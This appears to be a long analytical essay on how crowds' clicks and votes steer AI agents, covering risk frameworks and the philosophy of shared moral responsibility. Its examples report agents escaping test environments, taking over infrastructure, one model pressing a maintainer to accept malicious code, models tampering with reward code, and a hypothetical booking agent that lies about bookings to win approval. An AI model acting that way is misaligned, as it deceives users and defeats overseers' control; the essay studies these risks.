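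A crowd could lead agents to misbehave without rating any of them. Many agents read the same popular websites, and Anderson worries that something on one of these sites could make all those agents misbehave at once. If votes decide what appears at the top of the site, voters may help determine what the agents do next. But Anderson also cites an experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), which found that developers can currently prevent bad ideas from spreading between agents fairly easily.

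### What a capable agent would still need

According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), by September 2026 AI companies could no longer guarantee that their agents wouldn't form swarms and escape from test environments. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. In a UK AI Security Institute test described by Anderson, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. This resembles MJ Rathbun's dispute with a maintainer, but Mythos 5 would have done much more damage if it had succeeded.

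Agents therefore no longer lack the skill to do serious damage, and Truth Terminal's million dollars in tokens suggests that they needn't lack the money either. But nobody has documented a crowd giving a harmful aim to an agent this skilled. The agents at Hugging Face were expert hackers but had no audience, and Truth Terminal, which had one, mostly wrote posts.

One system could combine the two. Cursor already trains a coding agent every few hours on its users' reactions, and coding agents use the same tools as hackers. Programmers mostly reward code that works, so there is no particular reason to expect their feedback to give an agent a hostile aim. A more plausible danger is that an agent learns to get the result its users want without regard for anyone else's systems, like the assistant in Dragan's example that hacked a restaurant's bookings.

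### Institutions that no longer need people

The slowest route to harm doesn't require any agent to go badly wrong. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control of their societies through a series of ordinary decisions to use AI. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work and so can't neglect people for long.

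If AI systems do most of the work, the second reason disappears and the first weakens. Wages make up about 60 per cent of the American economy and consumer spending about 70 per cent. People who no longer earn wages have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. Losses in one area also make the others harder to repair, because companies that profit from replacing workers can use some of that money to influence laws and public opinion.

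Kulveit and colleagues add that where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. A crowd's clicks can reward such things. People click on flattering answers and infuriating posts that they might not endorse on reflection, and an AI system can find more of these faster than any editor could.

*Who's in Charge?* offers some evidence of how this might begin. Some users of Anthropic's chatbot sent romantic messages it had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with at least moderate potential to disempower the user became more common. The researchers don't know why, and different people may have been submitting feedback. They suggest that teams of people and AI will compete with unaided people before AI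 does so on its own. If those teams win while expressing the users' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people care about, even with a person nominally in charge.

But most of the argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on crowds. The main cause it describes is AI replacing human labour, which could happen even if no AI system ever learned from users' ratings. A crowd that steers an agent has real influence and uses it badly, whereas people in the final stages of gradual disempowerment have hardly any influence.

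*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. They also require institutions to respond too weakly for decades. Workers' share of the American economy has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century, through several waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people could move to others, whereas AI may eventually do nearly every task. This is a reasonable argument about very advanced AI, but it is a forecast, and the steps that would make the loss severe haven't happened.

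Crowd steering might also contribute to a catastrophe without causing one by itself. Bales suggests that several harms from AI, such as disinformation, cyberattacks and unemployment, could worsen one another until their combined effect is catastrophic. For example, a model that confirms whatever its users believe would make disinformation harder to correct. Bales aims only to show that such a crisis is plausible enough to study, and deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, so the paper doesn't estimate how likely it is.

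### What limits the damage

Crowds often reward blandness. Brach and colleagues classified two-thirds of Moltbook's posts as neutral and another fifth as positive, and found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 posts. The subject of a community made little difference to its tone. They think the overall tone reflects how developers had trained the underlying models. An agent that learned from such an audience would be more likely to become bland than dangerous. But a bland chatbot can still harm people who turn to it in a crisis, for example by mildly agreeing with someone who plans to stop taking their medication.

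Public backlash is another safeguard, and it ended the GPT-4o update within days. It works only if people notice a problem, dislike it, and have time to act. At Hugging Face, the agents went from their first working exploit to control of much more of the company's infrastructure in about a day. The public couldn't have reacted in time, and didn't know about the attack until later. Public pressure can also favour a model with known faults, as it did in the campaign to bring back GPT-4o.

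A large developer whose agent caused a disaster could expect lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, so it has good reason to fix dangerous faults quickly. It has less reason to fix faults that users enjoy, because these also bring people back. These pressures hardly apply to someone like MJ Rathbun's operator, who was anonymous and had no customers.

Crowd steering has not yet caused a catastrophe. Given how many people rate AI systems every day, that is good evidence that it doesn't routinely lead to disaster. It is much weaker evidence about capable agents, which have been in wide use for perhaps two years. If they had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, there would still be an 81 per cent chance of two years passing without one.

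## Whether this counts as misuse, misalignment or something else

The way a company classifies a risk affects who looks for it and how. A company looks for misuse by studying accounts and requests, and for misalignment by studying the model. If a harm seems to fit neither category, perhaps nobody will look for it.

Suppose a company trains a booking agent on its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's written rules forbid the agent to lie. When an airline's system returns an error, the agent sometimes says that it has booked the seat, and customers click thumbs-up before they find out that it hasn't. Training on those clicks makes the lie more common, even though no customer asked for it and nobody at the company wants it.

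### The booking agent in existing frameworks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, say that AI risks were usually divided into misuse and accidents at the time. The lies would count as an accident, because nobody intended the system to behave that way. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, people first blamed its vision system, but the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore propose also examining the pressures on people like those engineers, which they call a structural perspective. For the booking agent, this would mean examining why the company rewards clicks.

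A risk is structural in their sense if changing one actor's behaviour would leave it basically unchanged. Whether the booking agent's lying fits that definition depends on which actor changes. The agent would still learn to lie if one customer stopped clicking, but probably not if the company stopped rewarding clicks.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), sorts risks into four areas: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment occurs when an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. "Knowingly" has a weaker meaning here than in ordinary speech, and requires only that the reason for the harmful output lies in the system or its training, where the system could in principle predict it. The booking agent's lie counts as misalignment because the agent can see the error message and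 training rewarded the lie. If an AI system jokes about death to someone without any way to know that the person is at a funeral, that is a mistake. Shah and colleagues list sycophancy learned from raters' feedback as an example of misalignment, and the booking agent's lies have the same kind of cause.

The structural area covers harm that would have happened even if one person had behaved differently or one system had been better aligned. The booking agent's case falls outside that area because a better-aligned agent wouldn't have lied.

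The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The booking agent falls under malfunctions. Bengio and colleagues explain that a model can become misaligned when its goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one, as clicks are for good service. But they discuss misalignment mainly as a possible cause of humans losing control of AI, and a company can easily retrain a booking agent. The agent's lies are more like the unreliable behaviour that they treat separately.

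The AI Risk Repository is a database of more than 1,700 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI risk repository* that they built it partly because people use the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem. The database classifies each risk by whether an AI or a human caused it, whether the cause was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*). Each of these three classifications also has an "other" option.

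Two careful people could classify the booking agent differently. One might say that an AI caused the harm intentionally, since the database counts an expected outcome of pursuing a goal as intentional, and the lie wins approval. The other might say that humans caused it unintentionally by rewarding the wrong thing. The timing is also unclear if the company retrains the agent every few hours while customers are using it. The database's separate list of subjects is more helpful because it has an entry for AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, and names reward hacking as one cause. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the database's fourth version, which added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories.

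Companies' safety frameworks deal mostly with how much damage a model could do, whatever the reason. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself), so a lie about a flight would not trigger it. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it will handle persuasion outside the framework, including through its rules for how models should behave and its investigations of misuse.

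The case would be different if an agent with the same history were also good at hacking. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity is the only area that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level. Safeguards that depend on capability can protect people from a crowd-steered agent even if nobody has thought about crowds, but they do little about a weak agent with a huge number of customers.

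Anthropic's policy has changed more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, says that the first version tied levels of capability to required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put them in place. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap and rules for publishing risk reports. Anthropic (2026) calls the policy a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and false bookings are not catastrophic.

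Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks of similar scale. Under the code, manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. The booking agent's effects are too small to qualify, but those of a chatbot that misled hundreds of millions of people to win their approval might. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices match the code and a Californian law.

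| Framework | Where the booking agent falls | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident, with structural causes | Competitors who make it costly to stop rewarding clicks |
| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment | A company that knows about the lies and accepts them |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malfunction | A customer who deliberately trains the agent to lie |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative, by cause | AI and intentional, or human and unintentional | Whether one starts from the agent or from the people |
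| OpenAI's framework | Not covered | Dangerous skills, such as hacking |
| Anthropic's policy | Not covered | The potential for catastrophe |
| EU code of practice | Probably not covered | Manipulation of a very large population |

None of them would call it misuse.

### Aligned with whom?

Calling an agent misaligned requires saying whose wishes it conflicts with. Bengio and colleagues define a misaligned system as one that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. The booking agent breaks its developer's rules. It also gives customers what they reward with clicks but then leaves them stranded at the airport, which is against their interests. The planning agent raises a further problem because the clerk it harasses isn't a user.

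Shah and colleagues use the developer's intent as the standard, which is practical because the developer is the one who can retrain the model. They acknowledge that this standard covers only some of the concerns that other researchers include under alignment.

But if the company discovers the lies, notices that they bring in repeat business and leaves the reward alone, the harm no longer clearly goes against the developer's intent, so it is hard to call it misalignment. It isn't misuse either, since no user asked for it. This doesn't contradict Shah and colleagues, who say that their areas aren't exhaustive. Still, the agent is telling the same lies, and the company's acceptance of them doesn't make customers any better off. A regulator or a customer needs a definition that also counts the interests of the people the agent affects.

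Aligning the agent more closely with its users wouldn't solve the problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment methods plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they think methods without this drawback are possible in principle. An AI system that reliably does what people want will also do terrible things for people who want them. Similarly, the more an agent adapts to a crowd's approval, the more it adapts to approval that the crowd gave carelessly.

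### Instructions have a ranking and clicks do not

The large developers have said whose wishes count, at least when those wishes arrive as instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models, puts OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from operators (which it calls "developers"), then instructions from users. By default, it gives no authority to text from web pages and other software. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should think and behave, also generally gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. The order isn't strict, and operators can restrict what Claude does for users but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests.

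If the booking company used such a ranking and a customer typed "tell me it's booked even if it isn't", the model should compare the request with the company's rule against lying and follow the rule. It should do the same even if ten thousand customers typed that request.

Ten thousand clicks become part of a reward, and training on that reward changes the weights that the model would use to judge any request. The model can't refuse the clicks as it could refuse a request. The company can also include its rules in the reward, for example by having another model grade each answer for honesty. But a reward usually adds scores together, so enough approval can outweigh a rule.

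Suppose a lie earns 1 extra point from customers' clicks and loses 2 points whenever the grader catches it. If the grader catches 40 per cent of lies, a lie gains 0.2 points on average, so training rewards lying. If it catches 60 per cent, a lie loses 0.2 points on average. The company would have to discard every click on a dishonest answer to give the rule the same priority in training as in conversation, and it can only do that for the dishonesty it detects.

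The crowd can also get around the ranking through the agent's memory. When the planning agent looks up its votes, the count is only information. But if the agent then adds a line to its character file, that line sits alongside the hobbyist's instructions, and the agent may well give it the same weight. A reaction from people with no authority can then become something close to an order from the operator. A developer could reduce this risk by marking the lines the agent added and giving them less authority.

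### The dispute over accident and misuse

Some researchers think the usual categories fit many cases poorly, not just crowd steering. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) questions whether an outcome expresses only one party's values. In her example, a businessman called Bob can buy an AI system that makes strategy for his company. He suspects that if everyone does this, such systems will control everything within a few hundred years, but he buys one because his business will thrive in the meantime. The systems eventually spend all the universe's resources on keeping certain businesses nominally successful. This outcome satisfies the systems' values rather than Bob's, but it took many choices like his to bring it about. Grace says that Bob and the AI chose the outcome together. It required both a misuser and a misaligned system, and it may also have been an accident by whoever left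 the decision to Bob.

The booking agent's customers are much less to blame than Bob, who knew roughly what he was choosing. But as in Bob's case, several parties produce the outcome together. The customers get a moment's relief, the company gets good ratings, and the agent's behaviour earns reward. If any of the three were different, the lie might not spread.

Krueger (2023) makes a different objection in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, which is about risks to human survival. He considers most of these risks structural, like climate change. He argues that "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable and excuses the people who built the technology, while "misuse" suggests that someone wanted the disaster. In his view, hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit.

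Several readers replied that accidents are often foreseeable. John Wentworth said he associates the word "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody dealt with, as in industrial accidents. Rohin Shah, who later led the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but worried that talk of accidents leads people to think developers just need to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

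Steven Byrnes wanted to keep a way to say that the people who switched on an AI system didn't want what it did. In his experience, newcomers tend to assume that someone wanted it, even when he repeatedly tells them otherwise. But he agreed that accident and misuse don't cover everything. Two countries at war might each have AI systems that do what their generals intend, and together those systems might kill everyone. Krueger later added that he mainly objected to treating accident and misuse as the only options.

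Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" suggests, but part of it applies directly to the booking agent. Byrnes is right that it matters whether anyone wanted the lies, because a company looking for a culprit among its customers won't find one. Krueger is right that an unwanted result can still be foreseeable. As he told Byrnes, "A known side-effect is not an accident." OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o was public in 2025, so a company that now trains an agent on raw approval can hardly say that nobody could have predicted the result, though this doesn't settle how much blame it deserves.

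Ngo (2024), in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, would drop the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As agents become more independent, misuse will mostly mean giving an agent a bad goal and letting it pursue that goal on its own. From then on, the agent will look much like one that came up with the goal by itself. Ngo adds that the technical defences overlap. For example, a company has to monitor both its users and its models, and can use many of the same tools for both. Checking whether a model is only pretending to be aligned also resembles checking it for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it behave completely differently.

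The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained supports the point about backdoors. It gave harmful encouragement when a user's profile contained certain cues, although nobody had planted those cues as triggers. Methods for finding planted triggers might therefore also find the cues that a model has learned from its audience, whether or not anyone calls the model misaligned.

Ngo's proposed replacement suits crowds less well. He would group threats by "misaligned coalitions", which are groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. He would often ignore who is in charge within them. A terrorist group or a lawbreaking company fits this description, but the booking agent's customers don't, because they have no common plan, aren't seeking power and are themselves the victims.

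### What each answer would change

If the company treats the booking agent as a case of ordinary misalignment with an unusual cause, it will give the problem to people who can fix it. Shah and colleagues base their approach on the principle that an overseer should have all the information the AI system had when it produced an answer. Customers who rate a booking can't see the airline's error message, so they are poor overseers. The company could have someone who can see the error message check a sample of bookings, or it could wait until after the flight to ask customers for a rating.

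The label also makes the company more likely to expect worse behavior. Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained models in settings that rewarded minor faults such as sycophancy. Some of the models occasionally went on to tamper with the code that calculated their reward. A company that dismissed the false bookings as a customer-service problem would have little reason to test for such tampering.

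However, existing work on misalignment does not fully cover agents that change after release. Shah and colleagues leave goal drift to future work, and they say that examining a model is enough to tell whether it is misaligned on particular inputs. For the planning agent, that is true only if the examination includes its notes.

Calling the problem structural would direct attention to competition between companies. Suppose two companies have 50 customers each, and a company that trains its agent on raw approval takes ten customers from one that doesn't. If both do it, each keeps its 50 customers, and all 100 deal with an agent that lies. If one company then stops, it loses a fifth of its customers, and 60 people still deal with a lying agent. If both stop together, neither loses customers and the lies end. An industry standard or a regulation could get both to stop, but better alignment research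 at one company could not. The example assumes that customers don't notice the lies or don't mind them, which is more plausible when the agent flatters them than when their plane tickets are missing.

Competition of this kind may well exist, but it doesn't make crowd steering a purely structural risk. OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update within days without needing any other company to agree. Calling the problem structural could even delay a repair that a single developer can make by changing a reward. Shah and colleagues, for example, leave structural risks out of their plan because a single developer can do little about many of them.

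Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, suggest a better use of the idea, which is to treat structure as a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse. One can then ask how much incentives contributed to a risk without deciding which category it belongs to. For the booking agent, that would mean fixing the reward now and asking whether competition will tempt the company to put clicks back into it.

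A separate category would be useful if it led someone to do a job that nobody does now. One such job may be examining the crowd's feedback as a whole, since people who look for misuse examine individual accounts and people who look for misalignment examine the model. Before training, someone could compare what the crowd rewards with an independent measure of what is true or good for users. But a company can assign that work without creating a new category. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its ordinary release process.

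A new category would also create new disputes about its boundaries. Shah and colleagues define their areas so that each groups together risks with similar remedies, and crowd steering fits that standard poorly because its cases need different fixes. The booking agent needs a different reward and new training. The planning agent needs its old character file restored. When Grok echoed hostile threads, its operator needed to remove a few lines of instructions. All three remedies change what the agent takes from its audience. That is a good reason to study these cases together and write tests for them, but a weak reason to rank crowd steering alongside misuse and misalignment.

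Misalignment is therefore the most useful label for the booking agent, provided that developers list the crowd's feedback among its causes and keep testing agents that change after release. Taking crowd steering seriously requires separate tests and safeguards, but these don't require a new category of threat.

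## Who is morally responsible

A company can repair a badly trained agent without deciding who was to blame for what it did. But the clerk whose home address the planning agent published may want to know who owes an apology. The candidates are the residents who upvoted the jokes, the hobbyist who stopped reading the posts, the company that trained the model, and the agent that wrote and published everything.

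### The conditions for blame

People usually blame someone for a harm only if that person contributed to it, knew or should have known what might happen, and had enough control to act differently.

List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, suggests that an act contributes to a result if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce it. Suppose a joke about the clerk gets ninety upvotes, and fifty are enough to teach the agent that such jokes do well. Each upvote belongs to a set of fifty that would have fallen short without it, so every upvoter contributed. A stricter test, which counts an act only if the harm would not have happened without it, can't be right. It would imply that none of the ninety residents contributed, since eighty-nine upvotes would have had the same effect.

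*Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections* (Schmid, 2016) recounts two bombings that the philosopher Virginia Held used to show when ignorance is an excuse. Someone who throws an explosive through a window is responsible for killing the person inside, even if they didn't know that anyone was home, because they should have thought of the danger. Someone who rings a doorbell without knowing that it is connected to a bomb is not responsible, because they had no way to discover the danger.

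A resident who upvotes an early joke about the clerk is more like the person at the door. Upvoting a post that contains the clerk's address is closer to throwing the explosive, because the danger is visible in the post. In both cases the resident controls only one vote.

The hobbyist is easier to blame. He started the agent, told it to please its readers, and could have switched it off at any time. He didn't know about the address, but only because he had stopped looking.

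The model's developer had never heard of the clerk. It could foresee that some agents with memory would pick up bad habits from their audiences, and it could make its model more resistant, but it had no control over this forum. A company that trains a booking agent on its own customers' clicks has much less excuse, because it chose the reward and can see the results.

The crowd as a whole contributed more than any one resident, but its knowledge and control are spread among people who never make a decision together.

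The agent contributed most directly, since it wrote the posts. For responsibility, List also requires moral agency, the ability to judge what is right and be guided by that judgement. He sees no reason in principle why a future robot couldn't have it. A language model can already explain why publishing a private address is wrong, but the planning agent published one anyway, so it is doubtful how far such judgements guide the agent's actions.

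Penalizing an agent may still be useful. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) compares agents to ships, which a court can seize when the owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. A court could seize an agent's money or stop its software. This would help with an agent that outlived its owner by paying for its own servers, or one like MJ Rathbun, whose operator was anonymous. The purpose would be to compensate victims and prevent further harm, so no one would have to decide that the agent deserved blame.

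### Matthias's responsibility gap

In some cases, perhaps nobody meets all the conditions for moral responsibility. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that machines that learn would make such cases common.

1. It is just to hold someone responsible for a machine's action only if that person had enough control over it, which includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A machine that learns while in use gets some of its behaviour from its surroundings, after it has left the manufacturer.
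3. The manufacturer therefore can't predict or control what the machine will do in a particular situation.
4. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has better information, or runs where no expert is available.
5. So it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the things these machines do.

Matthias adds that society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the lift's overall performance will improve, but could not have predicted that wait.

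Crowd steering fits the second premise very well. Matthias writes that the programmer "transfers part of his control over the product to the environment", and he counts a potentially large number of users as part of that environment. The fourth premise fits some agents better than others. Nobody can read every conversation a popular chatbot has, but the hobbyist could easily have read his agent's posts.

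The usual reply is that whoever releases a learning system accepts the risk of what it learns. A developer knows that the system will learn from its users, releases it anyway, and usually profits. The developer can't then avoid responsibility by pointing out that nobody predicted exactly what the system would learn. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that using autonomous systems doesn't necessarily create a gap in responsibility.

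Matthias anticipated part of this reply. He accepts that a manufacturer might be to blame for selling lifts without properly warning of their dangers, but he treats that as separate from blame for the missed meeting. He also thinks statistics don't help, because the fact that nearly all lifts work well doesn't guarantee that this one will.

However, statistics are what someone needs to decide whether to take a risk. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines nuclear reactors with many components, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing and causing a catastrophe. Engineers can't predict which component will fail, but it would clearly be wrong to design reactors as if none would. Since the GPT-4o episode, developers have had similar general knowledge about the risk of training on users' approval.

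The two sides disagree mainly about what a developer is responsible for. Suppose two companies release identical agents with equal carelessness, but only one agent meets an audience that rewards cruelty, and it harms someone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes a similar case from Joel Feinberg, in which many people drive home drunk and one of them hits somebody. Feinberg held that only this driver is guilty of the injury, but that he isn't necessarily more at fault than the others. By the same reasoning, a developer can be fully to blame for a reckless release even if chance decided who got hurt.

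The reply is less convincing when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution. Matthias would say that any remaining harm falls into the responsibility gap. List thinks it is a mistake to assume that someone must be to blame for every harm. If an unforeseeable combination of pedestrians causes a stampede and nobody did anything wrong, he sees no missing responsibility, any more than after a natural disaster.

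Matthias now seems more interested in powerful companies than in unpredictable machines. According to The Irish Times (2023), he thinks closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical version of the gap. They set four requirements for any scheme that assigns responsibility to individual people or AI agents:

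- Only those who contributed to an outcome bear responsibility for it.
- Nobody bears more than they could foresee.
- At least one of them bears a substantial share.
- The shares together cover the whole outcome.

They prove, within their model, that no scheme can meet all four once the AI agents are autonomous enough and humans and agents influence each other in a loop. Crowd steering is such a loop.

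A simplified example shows why the requirements conflict. Suppose that what each party could foresee limits the hobbyist's share of responsibility to 40 per cent, the developer's to 30 per cent and the residents' combined share to 10 per cent, and that the agent can't bear any. The remaining 20 per cent can't be left unassigned, because the shares must cover the whole outcome, but assigning it to any party would exceed that party's limit.

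This conflict arises only if responsibility is a fixed amount that people divide between them, which many philosophers deny. In Michael Zimmerman's example, as the encyclopedia describes it, a group of people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle. He holds that each of them is fully responsible and that an extra pusher doesn't reduce anyone's blame. List also allows that the total responsibility may fall short of what people feel a harm calls for. The theorem is therefore a good reason to doubt that responsibility for every harm can be divided neatly into individual shares, but a weak reason to think that nobody is to blame.

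### Many hands in one organisation

Responsibility can be hard to assign even when no learning machine is involved. In government, so many officials contribute to decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) calls this the problem of many hands. Many people at OpenAI likewise contributed to the April 2025 update.

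Thompson rejects the common solutions of blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organisation as a whole. He would instead ask what each person caused and chose to do. At OpenAI, that would mean asking separately who decided to reward thumbs-up clicks, who heard that the model felt slightly off, and who released it anyway. A tester who raised the alarm would bear little or no blame. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise think philosophers have been too quick to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases.

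Adding up individual faults can give an unsatisfying answer to who is responsible. In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost 200 people died. An inquiry found that the company had been sloppy from top to bottom, yet nobody was held legally responsible on a scale that matched the disaster. List takes this case from Philip Pettit and discusses it as a reason to consider holding the company itself responsible.

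List and Pettit developed conditions for treating a group as an agent in its own right. The group must have something that works as beliefs about the world, something that works as goals, and the ability to act on both as new information comes in. Even a thermostat meets these conditions in a minimal way. To deserve blame, a group must also be able to make moral judgements and be guided by them, have access to the information it needs, and have control over its choices.

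A company can meet all of these conditions through its board, its rules and its procedures for handling warnings. An AI developer can therefore be to blame as a company even if no employee did anything very bad. List suggests that powerful organisations should have to show that they have such procedures before they are licensed to operate.

A crowd of raters is far from being a group agent. It produces a vote count, but it can't learn that someone is frightened, decide that this matters, and change course. People who coordinate an attack on a chatbot, as Microsoft said happened to Tay, do share a plan. List would probably call this joint action, in which the individuals are the agents, so each attacker is to blame for taking part. A forum with members, rules and elected moderators might qualify as a group agent, depending on how much the moderators can decide on its behalf.

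### When strangers ought to organise

Held argued in 1970 that even a random collection of people can be responsible for failing to act together. Schmid adapts Held's best-known case, in which a bully beats someone up in a subway car and nobody moves. No passenger could safely stop him alone, but two could do it together. Held thinks the passengers are responsible as a collection, because any reasonable person could see what they needed to do.

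In another of Held's cases, the right action isn't obvious. Three pedestrians find an injured man trapped in a collapsed building, but they can't agree on what to do first, so they do nothing. Held blames the group for failing to find a way to decide. The encyclopedia objects that this blame really falls on the three as individuals, and that they needed one sensible person to take charge.

Held believed that if a random collection of people is responsible, so is every member, though perhaps to very different degrees. Schmid objects that one passenger might beg all the others for help and get no response. She would have done nothing wrong, but she would still belong to the group that failed to act.

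Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, raises the problem of who belongs to such a group. If two people could have lifted a girder off a dying man, any two people who didn't lift it were equally involved in his death, including pairs who had never heard of him. Petersson would count only those who saw themselves as part of a group that could act, and whose failure to act came partly from that attitude.

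The residents on the forum meet Held's standard once the agent posts the clerk's address. They can all see the post and one another's replies, and the obvious remedy is to report the post and tell the hobbyist to stop the agent. They probably don't meet it in the first month, when the agent is only making jokes. ChatGPT users who rate answers don't meet it, since each sees only their own conversation and has no contact with the other raters.

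### Parfit's harmless torturers

A resident might accept all this and still say that one upvote is too small to matter. In *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, Gunnemyr (2021) calls the general form of this excuse the inefficacy argument. It is the claim that if an act makes no difference to an outcome, the outcome is no reason to avoid the act.

Parfit tests this excuse with his most famous case. At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks it is absurd to conclude that the torturers have stopped acting wrongly.

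Parfit gives two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. The first is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice, so a torturer who adds a thousandth of the pain to each of a thousand victims causes as much pain as he would by torturing one person. The second, for people who don't believe in unnoticeable pain, is that an act can be wrong because of what a group does together, as long as each member knows the facts and believes that enough others will take part. Parfit later gave up the second explanation. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are always enough.

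Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, also defends the view that single acts matter. He argues that in many cases an act has a small chance of triggering a large harm. Suppose the planning agent starts looking for old photographs of the clerk once a joke passes fifty upvotes. Most upvotes change nothing, but one of them sets off the search. If a resident's vote has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being that vote, its expected harm is a hundredth of the harm the search does.

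A tiny chance can matter a great deal when enough is at stake. Parfit estimates that an American voter in a large, closely contested state has about a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of deciding a presidential election. Because there were 200 million Americans at the time, the expected benefit of a vote for the better candidate was twice what the average American would gain from that candidate's victory.

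Some cases have no trigger, though. Vance (2025) quotes Julia Nefsky's description of cases in which the line between a better and a worse outcome is vague, so one more act can never cross it. Vance considers the harmless torturers such a case and concludes that none of them individually causes harm.

Crowd steering probably includes both kinds. A thumbs-up used in training changes the model's weights only very slightly, but because the model writes whole words, a slight change will at some point tip a reply from honest to flattering. The clerk's distress is more like the pain of the torturers' victims, because no particular upvote turned embarrassment into fear. Bloom and Jordan (The New York Times, 2018) make this comparison for online shaming and suggest that most internet users are now harmless torturers.

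Parfit's torturers know what they are doing to their victims, so the comparison fits people who can see that they are joining a pile-on. It fits badly for someone who rates a chatbot's answer and has no idea that anyone could suffer as a result. Ignorance of the combined effect can therefore be a good excuse, although the small size of a contribution is a poor one by itself.

### Procedures that leave nobody responsible

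In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study which ways of making decisions guarantee that someone is responsible for the outcome. They use a strict definition, under which a person is responsible only if, at some point, they could have guaranteed a different outcome regardless of what everyone else did.

In one example, a dean can answer a question yes or no, or pass it to a committee of three that decides by majority vote. No committee member can guarantee either answer, because the other two can outvote them. If the committee were the only decision-maker, nobody would be responsible for its decision, even a unanimous one. But the dean could have decided alone, so the dean is responsible whatever the committee decides.

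Naumov and Tao prove that this pattern holds generally when everyone knows what has happened so far. A procedure always leaves someone responsible if and only if every possible course of events includes a point where one person could have guaranteed either answer. They call such a procedure an "elected dictatorship" because the person with this power may differ from one course of events to another.

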